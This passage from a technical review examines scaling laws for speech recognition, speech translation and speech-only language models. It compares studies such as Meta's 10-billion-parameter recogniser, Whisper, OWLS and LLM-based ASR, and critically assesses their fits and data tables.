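The 1-billion-parameter model matched the accuracy of the 500-million-parameter model in 34% of the training time on Google's TPU chips. The 10-billion-parameter model needed even fewer updates, but each update was so slow that Li and colleagues considered the model impractical on the hardware available at the time.

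### Meta's 10-billion recogniser

A few months later, a team at Meta argued that English alone is hard enough to justify 10 billion parameters. For *Scaling ASR Improves Zero and Few Shot Learning*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2021) collected 4.5 million hours of English speech, mostly from public Facebook videos. (Without altered copies of some recordings, the total is about 4.1 million.) An existing recogniser with 1 billion parameters transcribed nearly all of it. The team then removed recordings with noise, doubtful transcripts or repetitive content, which left 1.3 million hours.

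Stricter filtering helped more than extra audio. After 100,000 updates, a 10-billion-parameter model had a word error rate of 7.21% when trained on 3.2 million hours of less strictly filtered audio, and 7.16% when trained on the more strictly filtered 1.3 million hours. On rare words, the rates were 11.00% and 10.55% respectively.

For the main experiment, the team trained encoders with 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, each size on three datasets of 13,000, 130,000 and 1.3 million hours of audio. These nine runs are the best-controlled comparison among these very large models because each made 200,000 updates with batches of 23 hours. Each run therefore processed 4.6 million hours, or about 350 passes through the smallest dataset and between three and four through the largest.

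Going from 1 to 10 billion parameters raised the average word error rate by a relative 7.3% with 13,000 hours of data and by 2.2% with 130,000 hours. It lowered the rate only with 1.3 million hours, by 4.0%. Larger models also gained more from extra data. Going from 130,000 to 1.3 million hours reduced errors by just 0.01% for the 100-million-parameter model, 1.7% for the 1-billion model and 8.5% for the 10-billion model.

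These results do not fit the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which a larger model always has a lower loss, even when data is scarce. A curve for Meta's grid would need a further term for overfitting, which here means that a large model learns the peculiarities of recordings it has processed hundreds of times. (The grid measures word error rate and not loss, but the loss on new speech probably rose as well.)

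The transcripts might also have held back the 10-billion-parameter model, since a model a tenth its size generated most of them. A model can still outperform the one that transcribed its training data, however. In *BigSSL*, pre-trained encoders that learned from the transcripts of a 100-million-parameter recogniser reached word error rates of 7.5% to 7.9% on YouTube speech, compared with 8.4% for the recogniser itself.

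Xiao and colleagues then tested the models on unfamiliar kinds of speech, both directly ("zero-shot") and after fine-tuning ("few-shot"). The table gives some of the word error rates in per cent. Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, usually from a stroke.

| Test | 100M | 1B | 10B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aphasic speech | 30.29 | 29.06 | 30.05 |
| Aphasic speech, after fine-tuning | 16.44 | 14.83 | 15.76 |
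| Videos under 45 seconds | 12.99 | 11.88 | 11.43 |
| Videos over 45 seconds | 9.17 | 8.72 | 9.33 |
| Videos over 45 seconds, after fine-tuning | 8.45 | 7.45 | 8.21 |
| Company earnings calls | 7.1 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Earnings calls, fine-tuned on 1 hour | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Earnings calls, fine-tuned on 5,000 hours | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The 1-billion-parameter model outperformed the 100-million-parameter model in every comparison. The 10-billion-parameter model outperformed the 1-billion-parameter model only on short videos and, narrowly, on earnings calls without fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues attribute the largest model's results after fine-tuning to overfitting on small datasets.

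The 10-billion model had the lowest error rate of the three on short videos but the highest on long ones, apparently because it had adapted too closely to the 10-second length of its training segments. Fine-tuning on 45-second segments helped, but the 1-billion model still made 9% fewer errors on long videos than the 10-billion model. The largest model also took 25 days to train on 128 GPUs.

General training helped much more than size. Models trained from scratch on less than 100 hours of aphasic speech had word error rates of 53% to 57%, and the largest model had the highest rate. Starting from the general model lowered the rate to about 15%. Together with the results of *BigSSL*, this suggests that a large model needs to train on a lot of audio, with or without human transcripts, before it can make good use of a small amount of transcribed speech.

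### Whisper and the return on data

OpenAI's Whisper is much smaller than the largest of these models, but Radford and colleagues examined the effect of transcribed data more closely. They trained a medium-sized Whisper model on random subsets of the 680,000-hour training set. The average word error rate on English fell from 30.5% with about 3,400 hours to 14.4% with 13,600, 10.9% with 54,500 and 9.9% with the full set. On FLEURS, which covers many languages, it fell from 92.4% to 56.6%, 36.4% and 29.2% with the same amounts of data.

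Radford and colleagues offered two explanations for why the gains from more data flattened at the end. Larger models and longer training might be needed to benefit from so much data, or data scaling for speech recognition might be approaching its limit. Meta's grid fits the first explanation, since extra data helped the 10-billion-parameter model but not the 100-million-parameter one.

"Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" fits a line to Whisper's error rate in each language against the hours of transcribed speech in that language, with both on logarithmic scales. The R² was 0.83, and the slope implied that the error rate halves with every 16-fold increase in data, an exponent of 0.25. Whisper made more errors in Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean than the line predicted.

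This is a real fit, but it compares different languages rather than following one language as its data grows. The languages with the most data also tend to resemble English or to have many relatives in the training set, so the slope may partly reflect those advantages. The subsets provide a check, because random sampling shrinks every language in proportion. From 3,400 to 54,500 hours, a 16-fold increase, the average error rate on FLEURS fell by 61%, more than the line implies. According to the line, the next 12.5-fold increase would have cut it by 47%, but it fell by 20%. The subsets used a smaller model than the fit, however. Chen and colleagues later found a looser relation between hours and error across languages in their own OWLS models, with an R² of about 0.5.

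### A criticism of the 10-billion models

Chen and colleagues complained that the Google and Meta teams that built recognisers with 10 billion parameters had used only internal data and had not released the models, tried to derive a scaling law, or studied the enhanced capabilities of larger models.

Google's training data was unpublished, as was nearly all of Meta's. Four published corpora, including LibriSpeech, supplied only about 63,000 of Meta's 4.1 million hours. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat either experiment, and they cannot run new tests on the models without access to them.

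The complaint that these studies lack a scaling law is also fair. Li and colleagues tested only a few model sizes and a single amount of data. Meta's nine runs would have allowed a fit, though not with the standard formula. Xiao and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of data must grow together, but gave no way to calculate how much of each to use.

The last complaint holds for Google but only in part for Meta, whose paper mostly reports how well models of three sizes handle unfamiliar speech. The paper did not test for new kinds of ability, and what it calls few-shot learning is fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters, rather than in-context learning. But it did compare what the larger and smaller models could do, and in most of the tests the model with 10 billion parameters did little or no better than the one with 1 billion.

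Omnilingual ASR meets some of these objections, because Meta released the models in all four sizes for anyone to test. But part of the training audio remains internal, and Keren and colleagues do not fit a scaling law, although they write of revisiting "the scaling laws of speech SSL" (self-supervised learning).

### Why the published models do not add up to a law

A trend line through all these models can't show how much of the improvement came from size, because their builders changed several things at once. Suppose error follows c·N^(−a)·D^(−b), where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of data, and each new model has ten times more of both. If error falls by 20% at each step, the trend determines only the sum, a + b = 0.097. The improvement could come entirely from size, entirely from data, or from any mixture of the two. All these possibilities imply the same error for the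 next model if it again has ten times more of both. But if a team increases parameters tenfold without adding audio, they imply anything from a 20% improvement to none.

On the 81 FLEURS languages, Keren and colleagues measured character error rates of 47.8% for Whisper medium and 22.6% for Whisper large-v3. The larger model has twice the parameters, but OpenAI also trained it on about seven times as much audio, roughly 5 million hours. We therefore can't tell from these error rates how much of the improvement came from each change.

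Google's Universal Speech Model (USM, 2023) has a 2-billion-parameter Conformer encoder, pre-trained with BEST-RQ on 12 million hours of YouTube audio in 300 languages. Across all 102 languages of FLEURS, the basic version had a character error rate of 6.9%, and a version with extra pre-training on text and transcribed speech had 6.5%. The two versions differ in training but have the same encoder size, so comparing them does not show the effect of parameter count.

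On the same test, the Omnilingual recognisers with the larger decoder had error rates of 7.2%, 6.7% and 6.2% with encoders of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Keren and colleagues attribute the largest recogniser's advantage over USM mainly to encoder size. That may be right, but the two systems also differ in pre-training audio, transcripts, encoder type, decoder and training task. The Omnilingual recogniser with a 3-billion-parameter encoder also had a higher error rate than the better USM version, whose encoder had only 2 billion.

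The training task alone could account for a gap of this size. Kutsakov and colleagues pre-trained 240-million-parameter encoders on the same Russian audio with different methods. After fine-tuning on 2,000 hours of transcripts, the word error rate was 5.18% with BEST-RQ, USM's method, and 4.62% with wav2vec 2.0, Omnilingual's. That is a relative difference of 11%, compared with the 5% by which the largest Omnilingual model beat the better USM version. With a hundredth of the transcripts, BEST-RQ did better, at 9.90% against 10.66%. A fixed correction for the method would therefore not make the two families comparable.

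Comparing sizes within a single model family avoids most of these problems, which is why Chen and colleagues trained every size of OWLS with the same hyperparameters. Even within a family, though, error may not follow a simple curve. A power law without a floor, drawn through the FLEURS results of the two smallest Omnilingual encoders in the first table, predicts a character error rate of 5.3% for the largest, but the measured rate was 7.5%. Adding a floor would let the curve flatten, but would mean fitting three free constants to only four points. A power law with a floor also fails on the Omnilingual corpus of spontaneous speech, where the reduction in error per doubling of size was 6%, then 3%, then 8%. Such a curve can only flatten as size grows, so the larger gain at the end must come from something else, such as the extra audio that the 7-billion-parameter model processed.

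## Can recognition and translation error be predicted from model size, data and compute?

A power law often closely fits a recogniser's error when researchers vary only one of model size, data or compute and test on one language. Predicting the error of a larger model is harder. In OWLS, the broadest study of this kind, the benefit of extra parameters in well-resourced languages shrank faster than a power law allows, and the benefit of extra data depended heavily on the kind of speech added.

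### Two earlier laws

At least two groups had already fitted scaling laws to speech recognition when Chen and colleagues presented OWLS as "the first set of neural scaling laws" for speech recognition and translation. OWLS may be the first for translation.

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained two kinds of speech recogniser on random portions of an 11,940-hour English corpus. One, Deep Speech 2, predicts characters directly from the encoded audio, and the other has a separate decoder. The team varied the model size and fitted a curve to the best result for each amount of data. The character error rate fell as D^(−0.299) for both designs, where D is the amount of data, so halving the error rate takes about ten times the data.

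This law holds only if the model grows with the data. A version of Deep Speech 2 with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of training audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. Hestness and colleagues expected the error of even large models to stop falling eventually, partly because some transcripts are wrong, but they did not see this happen in their experiments. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used such curves to estimate that speech recognition needed 33 times more data to reach a desirable accuracy. With an exponent of 0.299, that much data would remove about 65% of the errors.

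The other early law concerns one component of a recogniser. Many systems first produce a list of candidate transcripts and then use a second model to re-rank them. Gu, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Discriminative Speech Recognition Rescoring Models*, trained re-ranking models with 5 to 700 million parameters at Amazon, on 300 to 95,300 hours of transcribed requests to a voice assistant. They measured a normalised word error rate:

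WER_norm = (WER_after − WER_oracle) / (WER_before − WER_oracle)

WER_before and WER_after are the error rates before and after re-ranking. WER_oracle is the error rate if re-ranking were perfect and always chose the best transcript on the list. A normalised rate of 1 means re-ranking did not help, and 0 means it was perfect.

For models trained from scratch, the normalised rate followed (8.82/D)^0.0146, where D is hours of data, and model size made no difference. The formula gives 0.95 at 300 hours and 0.87 at 95,300. Because the oracle rate was 66% below the initial rate, this decrease amounts to a reduction of only about 5% in the actual word error rate for 318 times the data.

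Larger re-rankers did better only if they had first been pre-trained on a large body of text. With this pre-training, ten times the parameters had the same effect as about 5.3 times the transcribed speech. Gu and colleagues conclude that larger re-rankers make better use of their pre-training, rather than learning more from the transcripts. They also estimate that the smallest model needed 1,000 hours of transcribed speech with pre-training to match its performance with 30,000 hours without it. Such estimates are sensitive to small measurement errors because the exponent is so small. Under the law for models trained from scratch, a 1% change in the normalised rate corresponds to a twofold change in data.

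### The design of OWLS

OWLS consists of 13 models with much the same design as Whisper. Seven of them, with 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 9 and 18 billion parameters, were trained on the same 180,000 hours of speech. Another five, each with 1 billion parameters, were trained on different amounts, from 11,250 to 360,000 hours. The last has 18 billion parameters and was trained on 360,000 hours.

The data all come from public sources and cover 150 languages. In the 180,000-hour set, about 150,000 hours are for transcription and 30,000 for translation. English accounts for 73,000 hours, while about half of the 102 languages in the FLEURS test have less than 35 hours each.

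Every model made 675,000 updates with batches of 256 recordings and the same learning-rate schedule. This makes the comparison between sizes cleaner than in Omnilingual ASR, whose largest encoder also processed more audio. But one learning rate may not suit all seven sizes, so the results may not show the best that each could do. Google, for example, lowered the learning rate for its largest BigSSL encoder.

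Chen and colleagues fit the results with

WER(x) = b·x^a

where x is the number of parameters or the training compute, and a is negative. They cite the work on re-ranking as a precedent for modelling word error rate in this way. However, Gu and colleagues subtracted the oracle error rate before fitting, so their law has a floor built in, which the OWLS formula lacks.

### Model size

Chen and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each FLEURS language and report an R² of about 0.95. The fit is looser in some languages, such as English, where a straight line through the seven results on logarithmic axes has an R² of about 0.82.

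The paper emphasises the gains in languages with little data, reporting that the average error rate across the 50 languages with the least training speech fell from 59% to 45% as the models grew from 1 to 9 billion parameters. The per-language results in its appendix suggest a somewhat slower decline. For the 52 languages with the least data, the average error rate is 60% at 1 billion parameters and 49% at 9 billion, and it reaches 45% only at 18 billion. The improvement is substantial either way, but a recogniser that gets nearly half the words wrong is still of little practical use.

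On six English benchmarks, which include meetings, audiobooks and parliamentary speeches, the average word error rate fell from 12.1% with 0.25 billion parameters to 6.3% with 9 billion. This is 5.2 doublings in size, so each doubling removed about 12% of the errors on average. But the paper also reports that going from 2 to 9 billion parameters reduced errors by 11.3%, or only about 5% per doubling, so the first three doublings must have removed about 16% each.

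A power law without a floor gives the same percentage reduction for every doubling. If the 12% average had continued beyond 2 billion parameters, the 9-billion-parameter model would have had an error rate of about 5.4% instead of 6.3%.

The FLEURS results allow a more direct test of prediction, because one can fit the formula to the smaller models and compare its prediction with the largest model's measured error rate. The table does this for six languages. Each prediction comes from a power law fitted to the five models with 0.25 to 4 billion parameters. Error rates are in per cent (character error rates for Mandarin).

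| Language | 0.25B | 1B | 4B | 18B, predicted | 18B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16.8 | 9.7 | 8.5 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| German | 27.0 | 12.7 | 10.2 | 5.6 | 9.5 |
| Spanish | 27.5 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Mandarin | 26.9 | 13.8 | 12.3 | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| Icelandic | 108.0 | 91.2 | 77.0 | 64.7 | 72.1 |
| Georgian | 130.9 | 106.3 | 74.2 | 55.7 | 45.1 |

In the four languages with plenty of data, the predicted error rates are far too low. The Spanish error rate is twice the predicted one, and it did not improve between 4 and 18 billion parameters. This is partly because the smallest model did so badly that it makes the curve too steep. Leaving it out raises the prediction to 6.8% for English and 6.0% for Spanish, which is closer but still too low. Georgian improved more than predicted. Adding a floor to the curve would help with Spanish but not with Georgian, where errors fell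 faster as the models grew.

The formula is also hard to fit to the smallest models. With 0.25 billion parameters, the error rate was 259% for Korean and 509% for Hebrew, which means the model wrote long stretches of text that nobody had spoken. Doubling the parameters cut the Korean rate to 59%, probably because this failure stopped and not because recognition improved steadily. In Afrikaans, which has 5.5 hours of training speech, the error rate ranged from 87% to 152%, with no clear relation to model size.

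Some of the unevenness may come from the models' shape. The 1-billion-parameter model has 32 layers in both the encoder and the decoder, each 1,024 units wide. The 2-billion-parameter model is twice as wide but has half as many layers. Its error rate was almost the same as the smaller model's in English, Japanese and Catalan, and higher in Russian (18.5% against 17.5%). The 4-billion-parameter model is as wide as the 2-billion-parameter model but has 36 layers, and its Russian error rate was 14.7%. Liu and colleagues found a similar advantage for deep, narrow networks among much smaller speech encoders.

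### What 18 billion parameters add

The largest OWLS model, with 18 billion parameters, needs about twice as much compute to train as the 9-billion-parameter one. The table shows error rates in per cent on four standard tests, one each in Mandarin, English, Japanese and Korean. "18B, more data" is the model trained on 360,000 hours.

| Model | AISHELL (Mandarin) | LibriSpeech clean (English) | ReazonSpeech (Japanese) | KsponSpeech (Korean) |
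|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 6.2 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 17.5 |
| 9B | 4.8 | 1.9 | 7.3 | 15.8 |
| 18B | 4.8 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| 18B, more data | 4.8 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 15.0 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 15.1 | 13.4 |

With the same data, the 18-billion-parameter model outperformed the 9-billion one only in Korean. Doubling both the parameters and the data produced small gains in Japanese and Korean but none in the other two languages. The comparison with Whisper favours OWLS, whose training data include speech from all four corpora.

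The larger model shows more of a benefit on FLEURS. Among the 52 languages with the least data, it had a lower error rate in 38, a higher one in 13 and the same rate in one. But four languages account for most of the drop in the average. The error rate for Irish fell from 77% to 33%, after dropping by only ten points as the model grew from 1 to 9 billion parameters. The rates for Afrikaans, Yoruba and Hausa also fell sharply. In the other 48 languages, the average went from 45.4% to 44.7%.

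In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues describe the gains from 2 to 18 billion parameters as substantial and suggest that current recognisers may be too small. That reading is reasonable for languages with little data, but for English or Mandarin, models with 4 billion parameters already achieved most of the gain.

### Data

Hours of training speech predict error much less well than model size does, explaining only about half of the variation in error rate across languages (R² of about 0.5). Chen and colleagues point to spelling as one reason. Languages such as Spanish and Italian, which are spelled much as they sound, often reached low error rates with less data than English or French.

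To test how the amount of data affects each language, the team trained a 1-billion-parameter model on random subsets of the 180,000 hours. Error rates in most languages soon levelled off. In Korean, Polish and Dutch, they barely changed between 22,500 and 180,000 hours. In some languages, error rates rose with more data. Cantonese was one of these, perhaps because the model confused it with Mandarin, which had much more data.

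The team then added 180,000 hours from YODAS, a collection of YouTube recordings, and performance on the three stalled languages improved considerably. Chen and colleagues conclude that extra data soon stops helping unless it adds variety.

However, the YODAS experiment changed both the quantity and the variety of the data. Korean data grew from 1,000 to almost 12,000 hours, so the Korean result could come from either change. Dutch is better evidence for the team's explanation. Dutch data grew only from 1,700 to 2,900 hours, yet results improved more than when the original kind of data increased eightfold.

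The plateau may also depend on model size, since Meta's largest English recogniser gained far more from extra data than its smallest. OWLS tested the full range of data only at 1 billion parameters. Every run had the same number of updates, enough for at most eight passes over the 180,000 hours but more than a hundred over the smallest subset. The experiment therefore measures how much new recordings help when the amount of training is fixed.

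Error can follow a much more regular curve when a team adapts a recogniser to one language. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on up to 1,400 hours of Kinyarwanda speech. The table compares the measured word error rates with a power law with an exponent of 0.17, drawn through the results at 50 and 1,400 hours.

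| Hours | Measured WER (%) | Power law (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6 | 24.2 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 500 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| 1,400 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

From 50 hours upward, the curve is off by at most about 3%. It fails badly at one hour, where the fine-tuned model had a higher word error rate than the 44.4% Whisper had without fine-tuning. All the recordings came from one fairly clean dataset, so more speech of the same kind can keep helping for a long time. Unlike OWLS, this experiment allowed more updates for larger datasets and didn't divide the model's capacity among several languages.

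The exponent varies between languages. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) reports that, as the training data for one model grew from 1 to 50 hours, the word error rate fell from 22.7% to 3.2% in Afrikaans and from 27.8% to 7.1% in Xhosa. Those results imply exponents of 0.50 and 0.35. In some other languages, improvement slowed markedly beyond 50 to 100 hours.

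The effect of adding data also depends on the model. *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared recognisers on six languages. Increasing the data from 150 to 450 hours lowered the character error rate of Meta's MMS model by only 0.7 percentage points. Phi-4, which includes a text language model, kept improving up to 300 hours in five of the languages but got 5 points worse in Swahili.

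*Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription* (2025) fine-tuned several sizes of Whisper on different amounts of Patois music and fitted word error rate as a power law in both parameters and hours of music. The formula closely matched the results it was fitted to. The study also used it to estimate the error of Whisper large but did not fine-tune that model, so the estimate remains untested. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the OWLS fits.

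### Training compute

For compute, Chen and colleagues tested checkpoints from training runs of different sizes on English, Spanish and Turkish. They plotted the average word error rate against the number of operations used up to each checkpoint and report an R² of about 0.82. They conclude that early checkpoints give a reasonable forecast of a model's final error rate, which could save a team money by letting it abandon a poor run early. Forecasting from early checkpoints is a weaker claim than predicting a model's error before training starts.

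The same plot suggested that smaller models use compute more efficiently. In their slides, Chen and colleagues put the best range at about 1 to 2 billion parameters. Droppo and Elibol had found that larger models use compute more efficiently, but their acoustic models were much smaller.

The learning-rate schedule in OWLS probably biases its comparison toward small models. A compute budget that covers all 675,000 updates of the 1-billion-parameter model covers only about 75,000 updates of the 9-billion-parameter model. At that point, the large model has barely finished its 60,000-update warm-up and its learning rate is still near the maximum, whereas the small model has had the full benefit of a falling rate. A fair test would give the large model a schedule designed for 75,000 updates, just as Hoffmann and colleagues matched schedules to training length for text models. Without such runs,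 the OWLS results do not establish a compute-optimal model size.

### Compute when transcribing

A large recogniser also uses more compute per use. A small model can use the same amount by running beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts during decoding and chooses the best at the end. Chen and colleagues roughly matched the compute of four models in this way on the harder LibriSpeech test set.

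| Model | WER (%) | Compute (trillion operations) | Candidates kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 4.52 | 47.7 | 1 |
| 4B | 4.52 | 42.3 | 2 |
| 2B | 4.69 | 36.2 | 4 |
| 0.25B | 8.33 | 48.7 | 10 |

The paper takes this as evidence that larger models are better even at equal compute. That is clearly true up to 2 billion parameters, but beyond that the difference is small. The 4-billion-parameter model matched the 9-billion one's error rate with 11% less compute, and the 2-billion one came within 0.17 percentage points with 24% less. Elsewhere, the paper reports an error rate of 5.18% for the 2-billion-parameter model on the same recordings, apparently without beam search. If so, beam search closed about three-quarters of the gap to the 9-billion-parameter model.

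### Translation

Speech translation improved more with model size than recognition did. From English into German, the BLEU score rose from 16.6 with 1 billion parameters to 28.9 with 9 billion, an increase of 74%. When translating from English, the smallest model scored below 5 for nine of the 15 target languages, which means its output in those languages was unintelligible. The 9-billion-parameter model scored above 15 for 12 of the 15.

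Chen and colleagues fit BLEU with the same formula as word error rate, but with a positive exponent. The resulting curve rises without limit, although BLEU cannot exceed 100. A line extended through the two German scores would pass 100 at about 1.2 trillion parameters, and real progress would have to slow long before then. The formula can at best summarise the range in which the models go from poor to fairly good.

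In the other direction, into English, translation scores rose with model size for four of the five languages tested. The exception was Japanese, for which the training set held only one hour of speech with English translations. A larger model apparently could not make up for the missing translations, even though it also had 18,900 hours of transcribed Japanese speech from which to learn the language.

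More translation data did not reliably help either. The amount of data explained about 55% of the variation in BLEU. BLEU rose for most language pairs as the 1-billion-parameter model was trained on more data, but it fell considerably for English to German. The team suspects the model was too small for the larger dataset but did not test this. If that is right, separate curves for size and data will be misleading, because the effect of each depends on the other.

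### Recognisers built on text language models

Many newer recognisers attach a speech encoder to a large language model pretrained on text. A small adapter converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the transcript. The total number of parameters is then a poor guide to how much the system has learned about speech, because most of the parameters belong to the language model.

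*Seed-ASR* (2024) reports an early scaling experiment in which ByteDance trained encoders with 75 million to 5 billion parameters on 7.7 million hours of untranscribed speech, then fine-tuned them on a small transcribed set. Both the pre-training loss and the word error rate after fine-tuning fell almost linearly with the logarithm of encoder size. This is one of the few results that connect the two measures within a single model family. On a linear trend, each doubling of encoder size lowers the word error rate by a fixed number of percentage points until it reaches zero, which would not happen under a power law. ByteDance also increased the batch size for larger encoders, so part of the gain may come from more training.

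Connecting a speech encoder to a text model appears to reduce the benefit of making the encoder larger. In *FireRedASR*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained two families of Mandarin recogniser on the same 70,000 hours of mostly hand-transcribed speech. One family uses a conventional encoder and decoder, while the other connects the same encoders to Qwen2, a text model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the average character error rates in per cent.

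| Size | Conventional: total parameters | CER | With Qwen2: encoder parameters | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XS | 140M | 3.79 | 86M | 3.29 |
| S | 413M | 3.56 | 256M | 3.23 |
| M | 732M | 3.37 | 455M | 3.19 |
| L | 1.1B | 3.18 | 710M | 3.05 |

An increase in size of about eightfold cut errors by 16% in the conventional family and by 7% in the family with a text model. The text model helped the smallest encoder most, probably because it can use context to correct a weak encoder's mistakes. With the largest encoder, the two designs' error rates differed by only 0.13 percentage points.

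Xu and colleagues say they observe a scaling law in these results, but they do not fit a curve. A simple power law would not fit especially well. In the conventional family, model size grows by factors of 2.9, 1.8 and 1.5 over three steps, yet each step removes 5% to 6% of the errors. The share of errors removed per doubling of size therefore rises from about 4% to 9% as the models grow, whereas under a power law it would stay constant.

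Mu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR*, did fit a law, with compute as the input. They joined the encoder of Whisper medium to Qwen2.5, another text model with 7 billion parameters, and trained the system on Mandarin speech. In their best recipe, they first fine-tuned the encoder in its original Whisper model, then briefly trained the adapter and finally trained the adapter together with a small set of added weights in the text model. They repeated the last two stages with 2,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 10,000 hours. The average character error rate followed

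CER = 28.24·C^(−0.18)

where C is the total training compute in units of 10¹⁵ FLOPs. The formula matches all four results to within about 2%.

The exponent depends on whether C includes the compute used to train the encoder, which had already learned from all 10,000 hours in every run. The reported C does include it. Based on the reported totals, this fixed part is about 359 units, while the later stages took 118 units with 2,000 hours and 589 with 10,000. Total compute therefore only doubled as the data for the later stages grew fivefold. The error rate fell from 9.32% to 8.23%, which gives an exponent of 0.18 against total compute but only 0.08 against the compute of the later stages.

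The two versions agree within the measured range but diverge outside it. With the same encoder and 100,000 hours for the later stages, the published formula predicts an error rate of 5.9%, and the other version predicts 6.9%. The experiment cannot distinguish between them because all four points lie within a twofold range of total compute.

The order of training affected error more than the amount of compute did. With 10,000 hours of data, the best recipe reached 8.23% error using 948 units of compute. A recipe that skipped the initial fine-tuning and instead trained all the parts together at the end reached 10.43% using 1,898 units. Mu and colleagues repeated their best recipe with a larger encoder from Whisper large-v2, already fine-tuned on 13,906 hours of Chinese speech. The fitted exponent was again 0.18, and the constant fell from 28.24 to 27.76, so at equal total compute the larger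 encoder lowers the predicted error by less than 2% in relative terms.

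## How much more slowly do language models improve when trained on speech alone?

Models trained on speech alone improve much more slowly with compute than text models do on tests of language. Cuervo and Marxer found that accuracy on a grammar test grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.021 for speech models and 0.066 for text models. At those rates, a gain that requires ten times the compute for a text model requires about 1,400 times the compute for a speech model. The gap was smaller on two tests of story understanding.

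### From sound to units and back

Cuervo and Marxer studied textless models, which never receive a transcript. Their models follow the design of Lakhotia and colleagues, in which the k-means algorithm sorts the frames from an encoder such as HuBERT into a fixed number of clusters. Each frame goes to the cluster with the nearest centre, and that cluster's number is the speech unit. A fifth of a second of speech might become 10 11 11 11 21 32 32 32 21.

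Lakhotia and colleagues then merged identical neighbours, which shortens this example to 10 11 21 32 21. This discards how long each sound lasts, but it improved the results, perhaps because the language model could then process a longer stretch of speech at once.

The language model is a Transformer trained to predict the next unit. It continues a recording by repeatedly picking a unit and adding it to the sequence. A synthesiser, Tacotron 2, then converts the sequence into a spectrogram, and a vocoder, WaveGlow, converts the spectrogram into a waveform.

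The number of clusters is a compromise between clear speech and good grammar. With HuBERT, the synthesiser produced the clearest speech from 200 units, but the language model chose the grammatically correct sentence 57% of the time with 100 units and 53% with 200. Extra units preserve details of pronunciation that help the synthesiser but may make grammar harder for the language model to learn.

### Scoring a model by its probabilities

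A language model assigns a probability to a sequence by multiplying the probabilities of its units, each conditional on the units before it. Researchers can therefore test a model's knowledge of language without asking it questions or generating any sound, so Cuervo and Marxer did not need a speech synthesiser.

*The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021* (2020) introduced sBLIMP, a spoken version of BLiMP, a grammar test for text models. Each item is a pair of closely matched spoken sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The model gets the item right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Lakhotia and colleagues' best textless system scored 57%, while a system that first transcribed the speech scored 71%.

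*Textually Pretrained Speech Language Models* (Hassid, Remez and colleagues, 2023) introduced two spoken versions of StoryCloze, a test built from five-sentence stories. The model receives the first four sentences and has to give the true ending a higher probability than a wrong one. In Topic StoryCloze, the wrong ending comes from another story chosen at random. In Spoken StoryCloze, it is an ending that a person wrote to fit the subject but not the events. If a boy forgets his umbrella in a storm, the true ending might be "He came home soaked". The wrong ending might be "Her cake won first prize" in Topic StoryCloze and "He came home perfectly dry" in Spoken StoryCloze. A model can choose correctly in Topic StoryCloze just by recognising related words, but that is not enough in Spoken StoryCloze.

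### More than 50 models and 160,000 hours

*Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (2025) credits Cuervo and Marxer with the first scaling analysis of textless models. They trained more than 50 models in five sizes: 20, 85, 155, 309 and 823 million parameters. They encoded the speech with a version of HuBERT that produces 25 vectors per second, then used k-means to sort the vectors into 500 units.

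The training data contained 160,000 hours of English speech, or 10.9 billion units. About 88,000 hours were human speech, mostly audiobooks, and a speech synthesiser produced the other 72,000. For each model size, Cuervo and Marxer varied the amount of training from 2 to 128 units per parameter. At 128 units per parameter, the largest model would go through the data almost ten times.

For comparison, they tested Pythia, a family of text models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the written versions of the same tests. The Pythia models were all trained on about 300 billion text tokens.

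*Slamming* (Maimon, Elmakies and Adi, 2025) lists the accuracy of the 823-million-parameter speech model after training on 82 billion units: 61.3% on sBLIMP, 78.0% on Topic StoryCloze and 56.7% on Spoken StoryCloze. A model would get the same scores by reliably answering 23%, 56% and 13% of the items correctly, respectively, and guessing the rest.

### The loss curve

The lowest loss at each level of compute followed a power law. Cuervo and Marxer also fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the runs without repeated recordings. The table gives their constants alongside those Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted for text.

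| | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.87 | 521 | 1,488 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Speech | 1.73 | 13.9 | 39.8 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

For the largest speech model after one pass through the data, the formula gives a loss of 1.73 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.97. This is 0.24 above the floor of 1.73, so further scaling could lower the loss by at most 12%.

The floor of 1.73 is per speech unit and the floor of 1.87 is per text token, so they can't be compared directly. At about 19 speech units and 3.3 text tokens per second of speech, they come to about 33 per second for the speech units and 6 for the same words as text. This comparison is rough because the text floor comes from web pages, not transcripts, but it suggests that most of what remains unpredictable in a sequence of speech units is how the words sound, not which words come next.

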